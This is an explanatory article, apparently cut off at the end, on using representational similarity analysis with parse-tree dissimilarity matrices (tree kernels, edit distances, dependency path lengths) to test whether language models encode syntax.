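# Testing language models for syntax with dissimilarity matrices built from parse trees

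## What is compared when a model is tested for syntax by distances?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two representations of the same items by correlating their pairwise distances. Neuroscientists devised it to relate brain recordings to computational models. Researchers now also use it to look for syntax in language models. Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences, and a language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Developers usually train these models without grammatical analyses, so it is an open question whether a model's internal activity follows grammatical structure. To test this with RSA, a researcher measures the distance between the model's internal representations of each pair of sentences, measures how much the same two sentences differ in structure,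 and checks whether the two sets of distances are correlated.

A language model represents a sentence as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a linguist represents it as a parse tree, so the two can't be compared directly. But either representation can be used to calculate a distance between any two sentences, and the two resulting lists of distances are easy to compare.

### Layers, hidden states and sentence vectors

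A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and most models compute everything else from these starting vectors (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*). The model processes the vectors in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token and puts out a new vector for every token. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there.

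Most current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens within each layer. The hidden state of "dog" in a middle layer can therefore depend on the verb it goes with. Older recurrent networks process words one at a time and update a hidden state at each word, so the state after the last word can reflect the whole sentence.

A transformer produces six hidden states at every layer for a six-token sentence, but RSA on sentences requires a single list of numbers for each sentence. This list is called the sentence vector, and there are several ways to compute it.

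One way to represent a sentence is to use the hidden state of its first token. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, puts a special marker in front of every input and was trained partly to predict from that marker whether one sentence followed another. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, use the marker's hidden state as a summary of the sentence, which gives them 768 numbers per sentence at each layer. The marker can reflect the whole sentence because attention in BERT runs in both directions. In a model that processes text strictly from left to right, the first token's state cannot depend on anything after it, so researchers often use the last token instead. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses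 the last token in small GPT-style networks trained on an artificial language.

Researchers can also keep several tokens. Averaging their hidden states discards most of the information about word order. Concatenation joins the hidden states end to end, so six vectors of 768 numbers become one of 4,608. This preserves word order, but every sentence must contribute the same number of tokens, and the computation required grows with length.

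How a sentence's tokens are turned into one vector affects the result. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, collected about 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They ran the sentences through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and scored how well the nearest neighbours among the original sentences matched those among their partners, from 0 for unrelated arrangements to 1 for identical neighbours. The score is related to RSA but uses only close neighbours. With the last six tokens concatenated, it stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging tokens instead lowered the score at every layer, though never below 0.4, and informal trials with the last token alone gave a similar pattern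 with a weaker signal.

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) studied meaning by matching sentences with their translations in the same model. Averaging over tokens gave the best results, and single tokens gave markedly worse ones. One would expect this if translation reorders words and averaging discards word order. A weak result for syntax may therefore come from how the researcher reduced each sentence to one vector, and comparisons between studies that did this differently are unreliable.

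### Two kinds of parse tree

On the grammatical side, the usual starting point is a parse, an analysis of how the words of a sentence fit together. Linguists draw it in two main ways. Here is "The dog chased the cat" in both:

```
Constituency:  [S [NP The dog] [VP chased [NP the cat]]]
Dependency:    The → dog → chased ← cat ← the
```

A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases. In "The dog chased the cat," "the dog" and "the cat" are noun phrases (NP), "chased the cat" is a verb phrase (VP), and "the dog" joins the verb phrase to make the sentence (S). A dependency tree instead links each word to the word it depends on, so each "the" points to its noun, and "dog" and "cat" point to "chased" as its subject and object. "Chased" is the head of the sentence and depends on no other word. Lepori and McCoy (2020) note in *Picking BERT's Brain* that standard dependency parsing makes the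 main verb the head.

Both trees change in the passive, "The cat was chased by the dog", although the event is the same. "Cat" is now the subject, the auxiliary "was" is added, and "the dog" is in a phrase that begins with "by". "The girl praised the boy" describes a different event but has the same tree as "The dog chased the cat", except for the words at the tips.

### Representational similarity analysis in steps

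Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method for neuroscience, to test computational models against brain scans. Comparing the two directly requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording, and this is usually unknown. They instead compared tables of distances between activity patterns. They demonstrated the method on pictures of objects, relating brain-scan responses in two visual regions to models of widely varying complexity. Jalouzot and colleagues trace the idea to Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 called it second-order isomorphism. In this view, a representation need not resemble the thing it represents, as long as the relations among representations resemble the relations among things.

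Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, applied the method to neural networks on one side and parse trees on the other. For sentences, it goes like this:

1. **Choose the sentences.** The same set serves for both sides of the comparison.
2. **Compute distances in the model.** Run every sentence through the network, take its sentence vector at one layer, and compute a distance for every pair. A common choice is 1 minus the correlation between the two vectors, which, as a page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge sets out, is 0 for perfectly correlated vectors, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfect opposites. Cosine and Euclidean distance are also in use. The resulting table is a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per sentence.
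3. **Compute distances under a hypothesis.** Build a second dissimilarity matrix for the same sentences without looking at the network. If it comes from grammatical structure alone, it is a syntactic matrix. The distances can be graded, for instance with a tree kernel, which counts the fragments two parse trees share, or they can be as crude as 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".
4. **Take the upper triangles.** The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so each matrix holds every pair twice, and its diagonal holds only the zero distance of each sentence from itself. Keeping the cells above the diagonal leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances for n sentences, which is 6 for four sentences and 19,900 for two hundred.
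5. **Correlate the two lists.** Write m for a model distance, h for the hypothesis distance of the same pair, and m̄ and h̄ for the two averages. Pearson's coefficient is then

   r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)²]

   with the sums running over all pairs. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks.

Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of distances. Spearman's measures only how consistently larger distances in one set go with larger distances in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, say it is often chosen when a straight-line relation can't safely be assumed. Chrupała and Alishahi give Pearson's as their example, while Lepori and McCoy use Spearman's. The usual significance test for a correlation does not apply to either, because each of the n sentences contributes to n − 1 distances,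 so the distances are not independent. Researchers commonly shuffle the sentence labels of one matrix many times instead, and count how often the shuffled matrix produces a correlation as high as the observed one.

A modest coefficient is to be expected, because a hypothesis matrix isolates one property and leaves out everything else a network might encode. Lepori and McCoy therefore regard each such hypothesis as almost certainly wrong on its own, and ask which of two hypotheses comes closer. Papadimitriou and Prince reason the same way about single words. Their simplest matrix puts words of the same part of speech at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, and a near-perfect match would mean that the vectors encoded little besides part of speech.

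Researchers more often look for grammar in a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from those activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measures how strongly the property shapes the overall pattern of distances between sentence vectors. In Chrupała and Alishahi's example, a probe might recover sentence length very accurately from vectors whose distances correlate only weakly with differences in length.

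### Syntax in the brain

Researchers used RSA to study syntax before they applied it to language models. In *Syntactic Computations in the Language Network*, Tyler, Cheung and colleagues (2013) played 175 spoken sentence beginnings to thirteen listeners while recording the magnetic fields of their brains. Two thirds of the beginnings ended in an ambiguous phrase such as "juggling knives", which may name an activity or a kind of knife. A different voice then said "is" or "are", which resolved any ambiguity, and the listener judged whether that word was an acceptable continuation.

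Most of the hypotheses were matrices of zeros and ones. One put ambiguous items close to each other and everything else far apart. Another did the same for items where "is" or "are" forced the less expected reading, so the listener had to reanalyse the phrase. A third recorded only whether two items had the same verb form. Tyler and colleagues balanced "is" and "are" across their conditions, which kept the third matrix unrelated to the grammatical contrasts.

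The distance between two brain activity patterns was 1 minus their Pearson correlation. Spearman's coefficient measured how closely these distances matched each hypothesis at successive moments. The verb-form matrix matched activity in the left auditory cortex from 30 milliseconds after the onset of "is" or "are", which suggests that the method was working as intended. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that many earlier studies had tied to grammar, the ambiguity matrix matched activity at 36 to 190 milliseconds and the reanalysis matrix at 374 to 714. The evidence is stronger for the later effect (p = 0.014) than for the earlier one (p = 0.054). Two further effects in the left temporal lobe, during the ambiguous phrase, missed the usual significance threshold and are tentative, given that there were thirteen listeners.

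Brain researchers still compare dissimilarity matrices. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) builds them for syntactic structures in language models and in brains, then correlates them. In *Neural Coding of Multiple Linguistic Components During Reading Comprehension Across Development*, a syntactic model fitted several temporal regions of the brain better than six rival models did. But that comparison used four reading conditions, so each matrix had only six distances, which makes it hard to tell seven models apart.

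### Four sentences worked through

Six distances are enough to show how the arithmetic behaves. Take two active sentences and their passives:

- A: The dog chased the cat.
- B: The cat was chased by the dog.
- C: The girl praised the boy.
- D: The boy was praised by the girl.

Suppose a layer of a model gives the distances in the second column below. The third column is a hypothesis about words, with 0 for pairs that share their nouns and verb and 1 for pairs that do not. It ignores "the", which is in all four sentences, as well as "was" and "by". The last column is a syntactic matrix in its simplest form, with 0 for two active or two passive sentences and 1 for one of each.

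| Pair | Model distance | Words | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| A–D | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The model distances average 0.533, and each hypothesis column averages 0.667. For words, the numerator of Pearson's formula is 0.667 and the denominator is 0.706, so r = 0.94. For structure, the numerator is −0.133 and the denominator is the same, so r = −0.19. Spearman's coefficient is 0.87 for words and exactly 0 for structure. From either measure, one would naturally conclude that this layer sorts sentences by vocabulary and not at all by syntax.

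The table does not support that. Four of the pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) have no noun or verb in common. The sentences in these pairs are 0.6 apart when they have the same construction and 0.8 apart when they don't, so structure does affect the distances. Yet across all the pairs, the correlation between the syntactic matrix and the distances is slightly below zero. The correlation would reflect the effect of structure only with better-chosen sentences, or with a partial correlation that removes the effect of the words.

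## How is a parse tree turned into a dissimilarity matrix?

In the four-sentence example, the hypothesis about structure needed only two values because every sentence was either active or passive. But hardly any two sentences in a newspaper article have exactly the same parse tree, so a matrix with 0 for "same tree" and 1 for "different tree" would consist almost entirely of ones. Researchers therefore want graded distances between trees. Several are available, and which sentences count as close often depends on the distance chosen, because each defines syntactic similarity differently.

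### Counting shared fragments

A tree kernel treats two sentences as similar if their parse trees contain the same pieces. Michael Collins and Nigel Duffy devised the kernel that Chrupała and Alishahi later applied to neural networks. Collins and Duffy used it in a learning algorithm that chose among the many candidate trees an existing parser proposed for a sentence. *New Ranking Algorithms for Parsing and Tagging* (2002) reports that this reduced the parser's error rate on Wall Street Journal text by a relative 5.1%.

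The pieces are built from productions. A production is a node together with its immediate children. In "the apple", the noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, which gives the production NP → D N, and the two words add D → the and N → apple. A fragment is any connected part of the tree that has more than one node and contains only whole productions. [NP D N] is a fragment, but [NP D] is not, because it includes only half of a production. "The apple" has six fragments:

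```
[D the]            [NP D N]            [NP D [N apple]]
[N apple]          [NP [D the] N]      [NP [D the] [N apple]]
```

The raw kernel K(a, b) takes each possible fragment, multiplies the number of times it occurs in tree a by the number of times it occurs in tree b, and adds up the products. Nobody could compute it that way for full sentences, since the number of fragments grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Collins and Duffy, in *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language*, get the same total without listing any fragments. Every fragment has a top node, so it is enough to take each pair of nodes, one from each tree, and count the fragments that have their top at both:

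   K(a, b) = Σ Σ C(n₁, n₂)

Here n₁ runs over the nodes of a, n₂ runs over the nodes of b, and C(n₁, n₂) is the number of fragments the two nodes have in common. A recursive rule gives C:

- If the productions at n₁ and n₂ differ, C(n₁, n₂) = 0.
- If the productions are the same and both nodes sit directly above a word, C(n₁, n₂) = λ.
- If the productions are the same and the nodes are higher up, C(n₁, n₂) = λ · Π [1 + C(child j of n₁, child j of n₂)], where the product runs over the children.

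When λ is 1, the last line counts the ways to build a shared fragment from the top down. At each pair of corresponding children, the fragment can either stop or continue with any of the C fragments that the two children share, which gives 1 + C options. Choices at different children are independent, so the numbers of options multiply.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and makes large fragments count for less. A fragment made of s productions contributes λˢ, so with λ = 0.5 a single production contributes 1/2 and a fragment of three productions contributes 1/8. At λ = 1 all fragments count equally.

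Large trees have more fragments and so tend to score highly with everything. Dividing by the trees' scores against themselves corrects for this:

   K′(a, b) = K(a, b) / √[K(a, a) · K(b, b)]

The result is 1 for identical trees and 0 for trees that share no fragment. Chrupała and Alishahi subtract it from 1 to get a distance.

A straightforward program computes C for every pair of nodes, so its running time grows with the product of the two tree sizes. Most of those pairs have different productions and contribute nothing. Moschitti (2006), in *Making Tree Kernels Practical for Natural Language Learning*, skips them by sorting each tree's productions alphabetically and going through the two lists together to find the pairs that match. The running time then grows, on average, linearly with the number of nodes. Moschitti's trend lines, fitted to measurements on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, imply about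 7 microseconds for two trees of 50 nodes, against nearly 100 for the older method. At those speeds, the two million pairs in a set of 2,000 sentences take about 14 seconds with Moschitti's method and over three minutes with the older one.

### Taking the words out

As defined so far, the kernel also rewards shared words. "The apple" and "the pear" have the same structure, but only three of the six fragments match, so their similarity is 0.5. For "the apple" and "a pear", only [NP D N] matches, and the similarity is 0.17. A matrix built from these scores would partly measure shared vocabulary, so any network that encoded which words a sentence contained would correlate with it.

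Chrupała and Alishahi prevent this by delexicalising the trees, which means replacing every word with the placeholder X before computing the kernel. "The apple", "the pear" and "a pear" all become [NP [D X] [N X]], and the distance between any two of them is 0. The part-of-speech labels remain and can still reveal a little about the words. For example, the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, has a label used only for the word "to", so that word can still be identified. Delexicalising also changes only the trees, and the network's sentence vectors they are compared with still depend on the words.

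Delexicalisation slows the computation somewhat. A fast program skips pairs of productions that differ, such as N → apple and N → pear, but once the words are removed, every noun in one sentence matches every noun in the other and the program can no longer skip those pairs.

The next example adds an adjective, comparing [NP [D X] [N X]], for "the apple", with [NP [D X] [A X] [N X]], for "the red apple". The two noun phrases have different productions, NP → D N and NP → D A N, so C is 0 for that pair of nodes. Only the determiners and the nouns match. At λ = 1 each match counts 1, so the raw kernel is 2. For "the apple" against itself, the noun phrase contributes (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4 and the two words contribute 1 each, for a total of 6. For "the red apple" against itself, the noun phrase contributes 8 and the three words contribute 1 each, for a total of 11.

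| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "the apple" with "the red apple" | 2 | 1 |
| "the apple" with itself | 6 | 2.125 |
| "the red apple" with itself | 11 | 3.1875 |
| Normalised similarity | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.75 | 0.62 |

### Why most pairs end up far apart

At λ = 1, the distance between "the apple" and "the red apple" is three quarters of the maximum, even though most people would call them nearly the same construction. The kernel matches productions only as wholes, so one extra word inside a phrase changes the production, and every fragment that passes through that node stops matching.

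This problem is worse for whole sentences, because the number of fragments in a tree rises steeply with its size. Compared with itself, "The apple" scores 6 and "The dog chased the cat" scores 90. In their parsing experiments, Collins and Duffy found that two different trees typically scored about 100, while a tree compared with itself could score far higher, and they called the kernel "very peaked". After normalisation, identical trees are at distance 0 and almost all other pairs are at a distance close to 1.

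Chrupała and Alishahi found the same pattern in an artificial language of arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)–(3+7)), where the kernel placed most pairs far apart. A correlation is less informative when nearly all the distances in the syntactic matrix are close to 1, because a few pairs of near-identical trees then supply most of the variation, and Pearson's coefficient depends heavily on how the network represents those pairs.

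Lowering λ spreads the distances out, but it also changes their order. Take "The dog chased the cat", delexicalised and parsed as [S [NP D N] [VP V [NP D N]]] with an X under each part of speech, and compare it with three other sentences:

| Compared sentence | Similarity, λ = 1 | Similarity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The girl praised the boy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The small dog chased the cat | 0.35 | 0.73 |
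| The dog slept | 0.39 | 0.70 |

Adding an adjective moves a sentence further from the original than removing its object does when λ = 1, but less far when λ = 0.5. Using Spearman's coefficient doesn't remove this effect of λ, because the ranking of the distances changes.

There is no obvious way to choose λ. Collins and Duffy explain that parsing needs a discount because large fragments are numerous and each is rare, so a learning algorithm has too little data about them. Moschitti chose λ = 0.4 because it worked best on held-out examples of classifying the roles that phrases play around a verb, a task with known answers. A comparison with a neural network has no known answers, and choosing the λ that gives the highest correlation would build the desired result into the hypothesis. Chrupała and Alishahi report results for both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and their conclusions about untrained networks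 depend on which one is used.

Another remedy is to relax the matching. In *FastKASSIM* (2022), Chen, Chen and colleagues compare the labels of two nodes and ignore whether their productions agree. The noun phrases "the apple" and "the red apple" then match, which raises the raw kernel from 2 to 6 and the similarity at λ = 1 from 0.25 to 0.74. The change may matter less on real text, where they found a correlation of 0.97 between the relaxed and strict scores. Their rule, as given in the published pseudocode, can also make the dissimilarity matrix asymmetric, because the raw score for [NP N] and [NP N N] is 5 or 6 depending on which tree comes first. Averaging the two directions would fix that.

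### Counting edits

Tree edit distance starts from differences. Two sentences have similar syntax if it takes few changes to turn one tree into the other. Pawlik and Augsten (2012), in *RTED*, define three operations on trees whose nodes have labels and whose children have a fixed order:

- Delete a node, and attach its children to its parent in the same order.
- Insert a node between an existing node and some consecutive run of its children.
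- Change a node's label.

Each operation has a weight, often 1, and the distance is the lowest total weight of any sequence of operations that turns one tree into the other. As with the kernel, the program doesn't search all the sequences. It compares the two trees from the top. At each step it tries deleting the current node of one tree, inserting the current node of the other, or pairing the two nodes, which adds weight only if the label changes. It keeps the option with the lowest total weight. When it reaches a row of several subtrees, pairing means matching the last subtree in each row and comparing the remaining subtrees separately.

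The trees for "the apple" and "the red apple" can be written simply as [NP D N] and [NP D A N]. Their NP, D and N nodes match, so the only edit needed is to insert A, and the distance is 1. If the trees keep an X under each part of speech, the X under A must also be inserted, and the distance is 2.

With edit distance, a small difference in structure always produces a small distance. Turning the tree for "The dog chased the cat" into the tree for "The small dog chased the cat" takes one edit. Turning it into the tree for "The dog slept" takes three, because the object's NP, D and N must all be deleted.

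The main difficulty is that raw edit distances partly measure length, because two long sentences have more nodes to change than two short ones. An earlier metric called CASSIM divides the distance by the combined number of nodes minus 2. For the two noun phrases this gives 1/(3 + 4 − 2) = 0.2, whereas the kernel at λ = 1 gave 0.75. Chen and colleagues point out that this correction can make sentences with entirely different grammatical categories count as only moderately different. If two large trees have the same shape but no label in common, the shortest sequence of edits relabels every node once, and the normalised distance is about 0.5.

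Chen and colleagues tested CASSIM against their relaxed kernel on 472 short English texts by 118 crowd workers, who were asked to imitate the syntax of a prompt. Two texts should therefore count as similar only if they were written for the same prompt. The kernel sorted 88.3% of the pairs correctly. CASSIM sorted 25.1% correctly, because it rated nearly all pairs as similar, and 48.8% after a correction that spread its scores out evenly. The two metrics' scores had a correlation of −0.33, agreeing on pairs that the kernel rated as similar and disagreeing on the rest. Each score averages over matched sentences in whole texts, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller for single sentences. Still, a network whose distances followed one metric could easily fail to follow the other, even though both are meant to measure syntactic similarity.

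Edit distance also handles moved phrases badly. Suppose "in the garden" moves from the end of a sentence to the beginning. No operation moves a phrase, so the program has to delete nodes in one place and insert them in another, and the distance grows with the length of the phrase. For this reason, *StructLens* (2026), which compares trees extracted from different layers of a language model, instead counts the links between nodes that are in one tree but not the other, so a subtree that moves intact adds little to the distance. A kernel also avoids the problem, because it compares every node in one tree with every node in the other, wherever they are. The moved phrase keeps all its internal fragments, and only the productions around it change.

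The time needed to compute edit distance depends on the algorithm. In 1979, Tai published the first algorithm that avoided exponential time, but its running time grew with the sixth power of tree size. Zhang and Shasha's 1989 algorithm reduced the worst case to the fourth power, and comes close to the second power for shallow, bushy trees. A later algorithm by Demaine and colleagues never exceeds the third power, but often needs that much time even on trees that Zhang and Shasha's algorithm handles quickly. Pawlik and Augsten's RTED also never exceeds the third power, and it chooses the best order of steps for each pair of trees before it starts. It could need twice the memory of its competitors, a problem that Pawlik and Augsten addressed in *Tree edit distance* (2016). On their reference site, *Compare your trees with ease*, they now recommend RTED's successor, APTED.

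A much faster general method for computing tree edit distance is unlikely. *Faster Weighted and Unweighted Tree Edit Distance and APSP Equivalence* (Nogler, 2024) shows that when edits can have different weights, the problem is as hard as finding the shortest paths between all points in a network, which computer scientists believe requires roughly cubic time. Faster algorithms exist when every edit has a weight of 1. For parse trees with a few dozen nodes, these limits hardly matter, and the number of sentence pairs is a greater concern.

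### Depth and part-of-speech sequence

Cruder measures take much less computation and help to show what a richer one adds. One is the difference in depth between two sentences' trees, where depth is the number of steps from the top to the lowest word. Chrupała and Alishahi used this for their arithmetic expressions, where the difference rarely exceeded 7. The distance is 0 between any two trees of equal depth, such as those for "the apple" and "the red apple", whatever phrases they contain. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a correlation with depth may be due to length. Depth also depends on the grammar used, since some grammars insert intermediate phrases that others leave out.

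One can also ignore the tree and compare only the sequence of parts of speech, setting the distance to 0 if two sentences have the same sequence and 1 otherwise. "The apple" is D N and "the red apple" is D A N, so the distance is 1, the same as between "the apple" and a sentence of forty words. Almost all pairs of sentences in ordinary text would be at distance 1, so this measure suits sentences that a researcher has constructed to match. It also misses some structure. "She saw the man with the telescope" has one sequence of parts of speech but two parses, depending on whether she used the telescope or the man had it. Two sentences of this form get distance 0 even if the context makes clear that their structures differ, whereas a kernel or an edit distance would separate them.

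### Kernels and edits on dependency trees

The kernel and edit distance both work on any tree with ordered children, so they can also compare dependency trees. However, the nodes of a dependency tree are the words themselves, so replacing every word with X would leave only the tree's shape. Researchers therefore usually label each node with its part of speech or grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

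The strict kernel fits dependency trees poorly because a head and all its dependents form a single production, and heads often have many dependents. Moschitti's *Efficient Convolution Kernels for Dependency and Constituent Syntactic Trees* gives the example of "direct stock purchase plan", where "plan" has three dependents. The strict kernel can match only all three or none, so it counts no match between this phrase and "stock purchase plan". With parts of speech as labels, the dependency trees for "the apple" and "the red apple" are [N D] and [N D A]. They share no whole production, so their similarity is 0 and their distance is the maximum.

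Moschitti's partial tree kernel lets a fragment include any selection of a node's children, as long as they stay in order. One discount reduces the weight of tall fragments, and another that of selections that skip children. Without discounting, the similarity of [N D] and [N D A] becomes 0.71. In experiments on classifying questions and the roles of phrases, Moschitti found the partial kernel slightly less accurate than the strict one on constituency trees and much more accurate on dependency trees. Its worst-case running time is longer than the strict kernel's, but its average running time still grows linearly with the number of nodes.

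Grammatical relations are awkward to handle with edit distance because they belong to the links between nodes, while the edit operations act on the nodes themselves. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2020), in *XTE*, turn each relation into an extra node between the two words it connects, and then run APTED. They keep the words because they want to know whether one sentence follows from another, and they weight replacing a node more heavily than inserting or deleting one because a replacement changes either a relation or a word. Their encoding would suit a syntactic matrix if the words were removed, but their correction for size would not, because it divides the edit distance by the difference between the two trees' sizes, which is zero when the trees are the same size.

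### Distances between the words of one sentence

The distances so far are between sentences, but a dependency tree also gives distances between the words of a single sentence. These form a dissimilarity matrix with one row and one column per word. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, define the distance between two words as the number of links on the shortest path between them, ignoring the direction of the links. The matrix contains the same information as the undirected tree, because joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree. It does not record the type of each relation or which word is the head.

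"The doctors by the cars are ugly" shows how far such distances can depart from word order. Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, makes "ugly" the head of the sentence, with "doctors" as its subject and "are" attached to it:

```
ugly
├── doctors
│   ├── The
│   └── cars
│       ├── by
│       └── the
└── are
```

The path from "are" to "doctors" goes through "ugly" and has two steps. The path from "are" to "cars" continues through "doctors" and has three. In the string, "cars" is right before "are", and "doctors" is four words away. So "are" is closer to "doctors", the word it agrees with, in the tree, but closer to "cars" in the string. If "are" were the head instead, as in some other schemes, the distances would be one and two steps, and "doctors" would still be closer.

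A researcher can compare this matrix with the distances between the hidden states of the same seven words at some layer, and repeat the comparison over many sentences. A match could be due to word position instead of syntax, since a network may simply give neighbouring words similar hidden states. This is a bigger problem for some sentences than for others. The Pearson correlation between tree distance and string distance is only 0.14 over the 21 pairs of words in "The doctors by the cars are ugly", but 0.70 over the ten pairs in "The dog chased the cat". On the second sentence, a network that encoded only word position could appear to follow the tree quite closely.

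The structural probe targets the same path lengths, but unlike RSA, it trains a transformation of the hidden states so that the distances between them match those in the tree.

### The constructions compared

The distances in the table are between "the apple" and "the red apple", using delexicalised constituency trees. "Size" means the number of nodes in a tree or words in a sentence. The table gives the computation needed for one pair of sentences, except in the last row.

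| Construction | Distance | What it ignores | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree kernel, λ = 1 | 0.75 | Where a shared fragment occurs; any production that matches only in part | Grows with size on average, with its square at worst |
| Tree kernel, λ = 0.5 | 0.62 | The same, with less weight on large fragments | The same |
| Partial tree kernel, no discounts, no X nodes | 0.26 | Where a shared fragment occurs; children that the fragment skips | Grows with size on average, with at least its square at worst |
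| Tree edit distance, normalised | 0.20 | That a moved phrase is still the same phrase | Grows with the cube of size at worst |
| Difference in tree depth | 0 | Everything except the longest branch | Grows with size |
| Identity of part-of-speech sequence | 1 | How words group into phrases; how much two sequences differ | Grows with size |
| Path length between words | Applies within one sentence | Word order, direction of links and type of relation | Grows with the square of size for all pairs of words |

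## How well do neural encoders match parse trees?

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) were the first to compare one of these constructions, the tree kernel, with neural networks. They began with an artificial language in which they knew what each network had to learn, and then moved to English. A correlation of 0.3 on English sentences is hard to interpret without first seeing the method's results for a network that needs the tree and for networks that don't.

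### Arithmetic with a known answer

The artificial language consists of fully bracketed sums and differences of single digits, calculated modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of a sum and adding 10 to a negative result. In ((6+2)−(3+7)), the left bracket gives 8 and the right gives 0, so the value is 8.

An arithmetic expression's value and structure can vary separately. Modulo 10, (6−(2+3)) and ((6−2)+7) both equal 1 but have trees of different shapes, while (6−(2+3)) and (1+(4−9)) have trees of the same shape but equal 1 and 6. If a network's vectors reflect only one of these properties, the distances between them will show which.

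Chrupała and Alishahi used four encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector. All had the same LSTM (long short-term memory) architecture, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. Three were trained on different tasks, and the fourth, the untrained baseline, kept its random starting weights. The example outputs in the table come from Chrupała and Alishahi's talk on the study. The scores are correlations between the similarities of an encoder's vectors and tree-kernel similarities at λ = 0.5.

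| Encoder | Correct output for (6−(2+3)) | Correlation with tree kernel | Difference from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | −0.33 | |
| Value | 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Tree depth | 2 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Translation | (−6(+23)) | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The translation task moves each operator in front of the two things it combines. This requires a network to identify which parts of the expression belong together and pass that information on, along with every digit. Only the encoder trained on this task had a clearly positive score, as one would hope if the method works.

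The depth task requires much less information about structure. A network can solve it by counting unclosed brackets and remembering the highest count, without distinguishing (6−(2+3)) from ((6−2)+7), which both have depth 2.

In the value task, the network can't evaluate expressions reliably without using the brackets, so it presumably used the structure in some way. But after reading the last symbol, it needs to keep only the answer, which is one of ten possible values, and it can discard the tree. Its score of 0.01 therefore describes only the final vector, not the computation that produced it.

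Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, observed something similar during training. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages and compared the similarities between last-layer vectors with those expected from each language's hidden categories. In the simplest language, every input had a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own answer. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors, and in some networks the correlation with the expected similarities came close to 1. The correlation fell with further training, and the larger networks moved towards an arrangement in which inputs with the same answer have the same vector and the vectors for different answers are all equally far apart.

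In their third language, the last word of each sequence had to match the category of an earlier word, and a tree determined which one. The correlation with the categories again rose steeply and then declined, though more slowly, and narrow networks kept more of it than wide ones. The matrices in these experiments recorded shared categories, not similarities between trees. Still, the first language shows how a network can learn an answer that depends on a category while its vectors stop showing which answers share that category. A low correlation late in training is therefore weak evidence that a network failed to learn something.

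### Why the untrained encoder scored below zero

Random weights gave a correlation of −0.33, where one might expect a value near 0. The negative score means that pairs of expressions with relatively similar vectors tended to have relatively different trees. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute it to the different average levels of the two sets of similarities. That can't be the reason, because Pearson's formula subtracts the average from each set. Adding 0.5 to every similarity in one set would leave the coefficient unchanged.

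Length could produce this pattern, though this is conjecture. Ignoring the digits and operators, an expression with one operation has one possible tree. Expressions with two, three and four operations have 2, 5 and 14 possible trees, respectively. Expressions of the same length therefore often share a tree when they are short but seldom when they are long.

An untrained LSTM may have the opposite tendency. When its random weights are small and its biases are zero, the gate that preserves its memory stays close to one half, so the trace of each symbol shrinks by about half at every step and falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Two long expressions that end in the same few symbols, such as a run of closing brackets, would get almost the same vector whatever came before. In a short expression, most of the symbols are still recent enough to affect the vector. Long expressions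 would therefore be close together in the network even though they are far apart under the kernel.

Whatever its exact cause, the pattern comes from the architecture and the inputs, since an encoder shows it before training. The untrained score is therefore a better baseline than zero for measuring the effect of training. Training raised the translation encoder's correlation by 0.86 over that baseline.

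The difference can also be misleading. The value encoder gained 0.34 and the depth encoder 0.27, but both ended near zero, so training may have erased the original pattern without adding anything tree-like. The evidence for the translation encoder is stronger because its score is well above both zero and the baseline.

### Regression on similarities to anchor sentences

Chrupała and Alishahi also proposed a second method, which combines RSA with a probe. Probes normally predict a label or a number, and a parse tree is neither. Researchers had worked around this by predicting simpler properties, such as a tree's depth. The new method describes each tree by its similarity to a fixed set of other trees, which turns it into a list of numbers that a regression can predict:

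1. **Set aside 200 anchors.** These are expressions or sentences that serve as points of reference.
2. **Describe each remaining sentence by its vector.** Compute the cosine similarity between the network's vector for sentence s and its vector for each anchor. This gives a list of 200 numbers, x(s).
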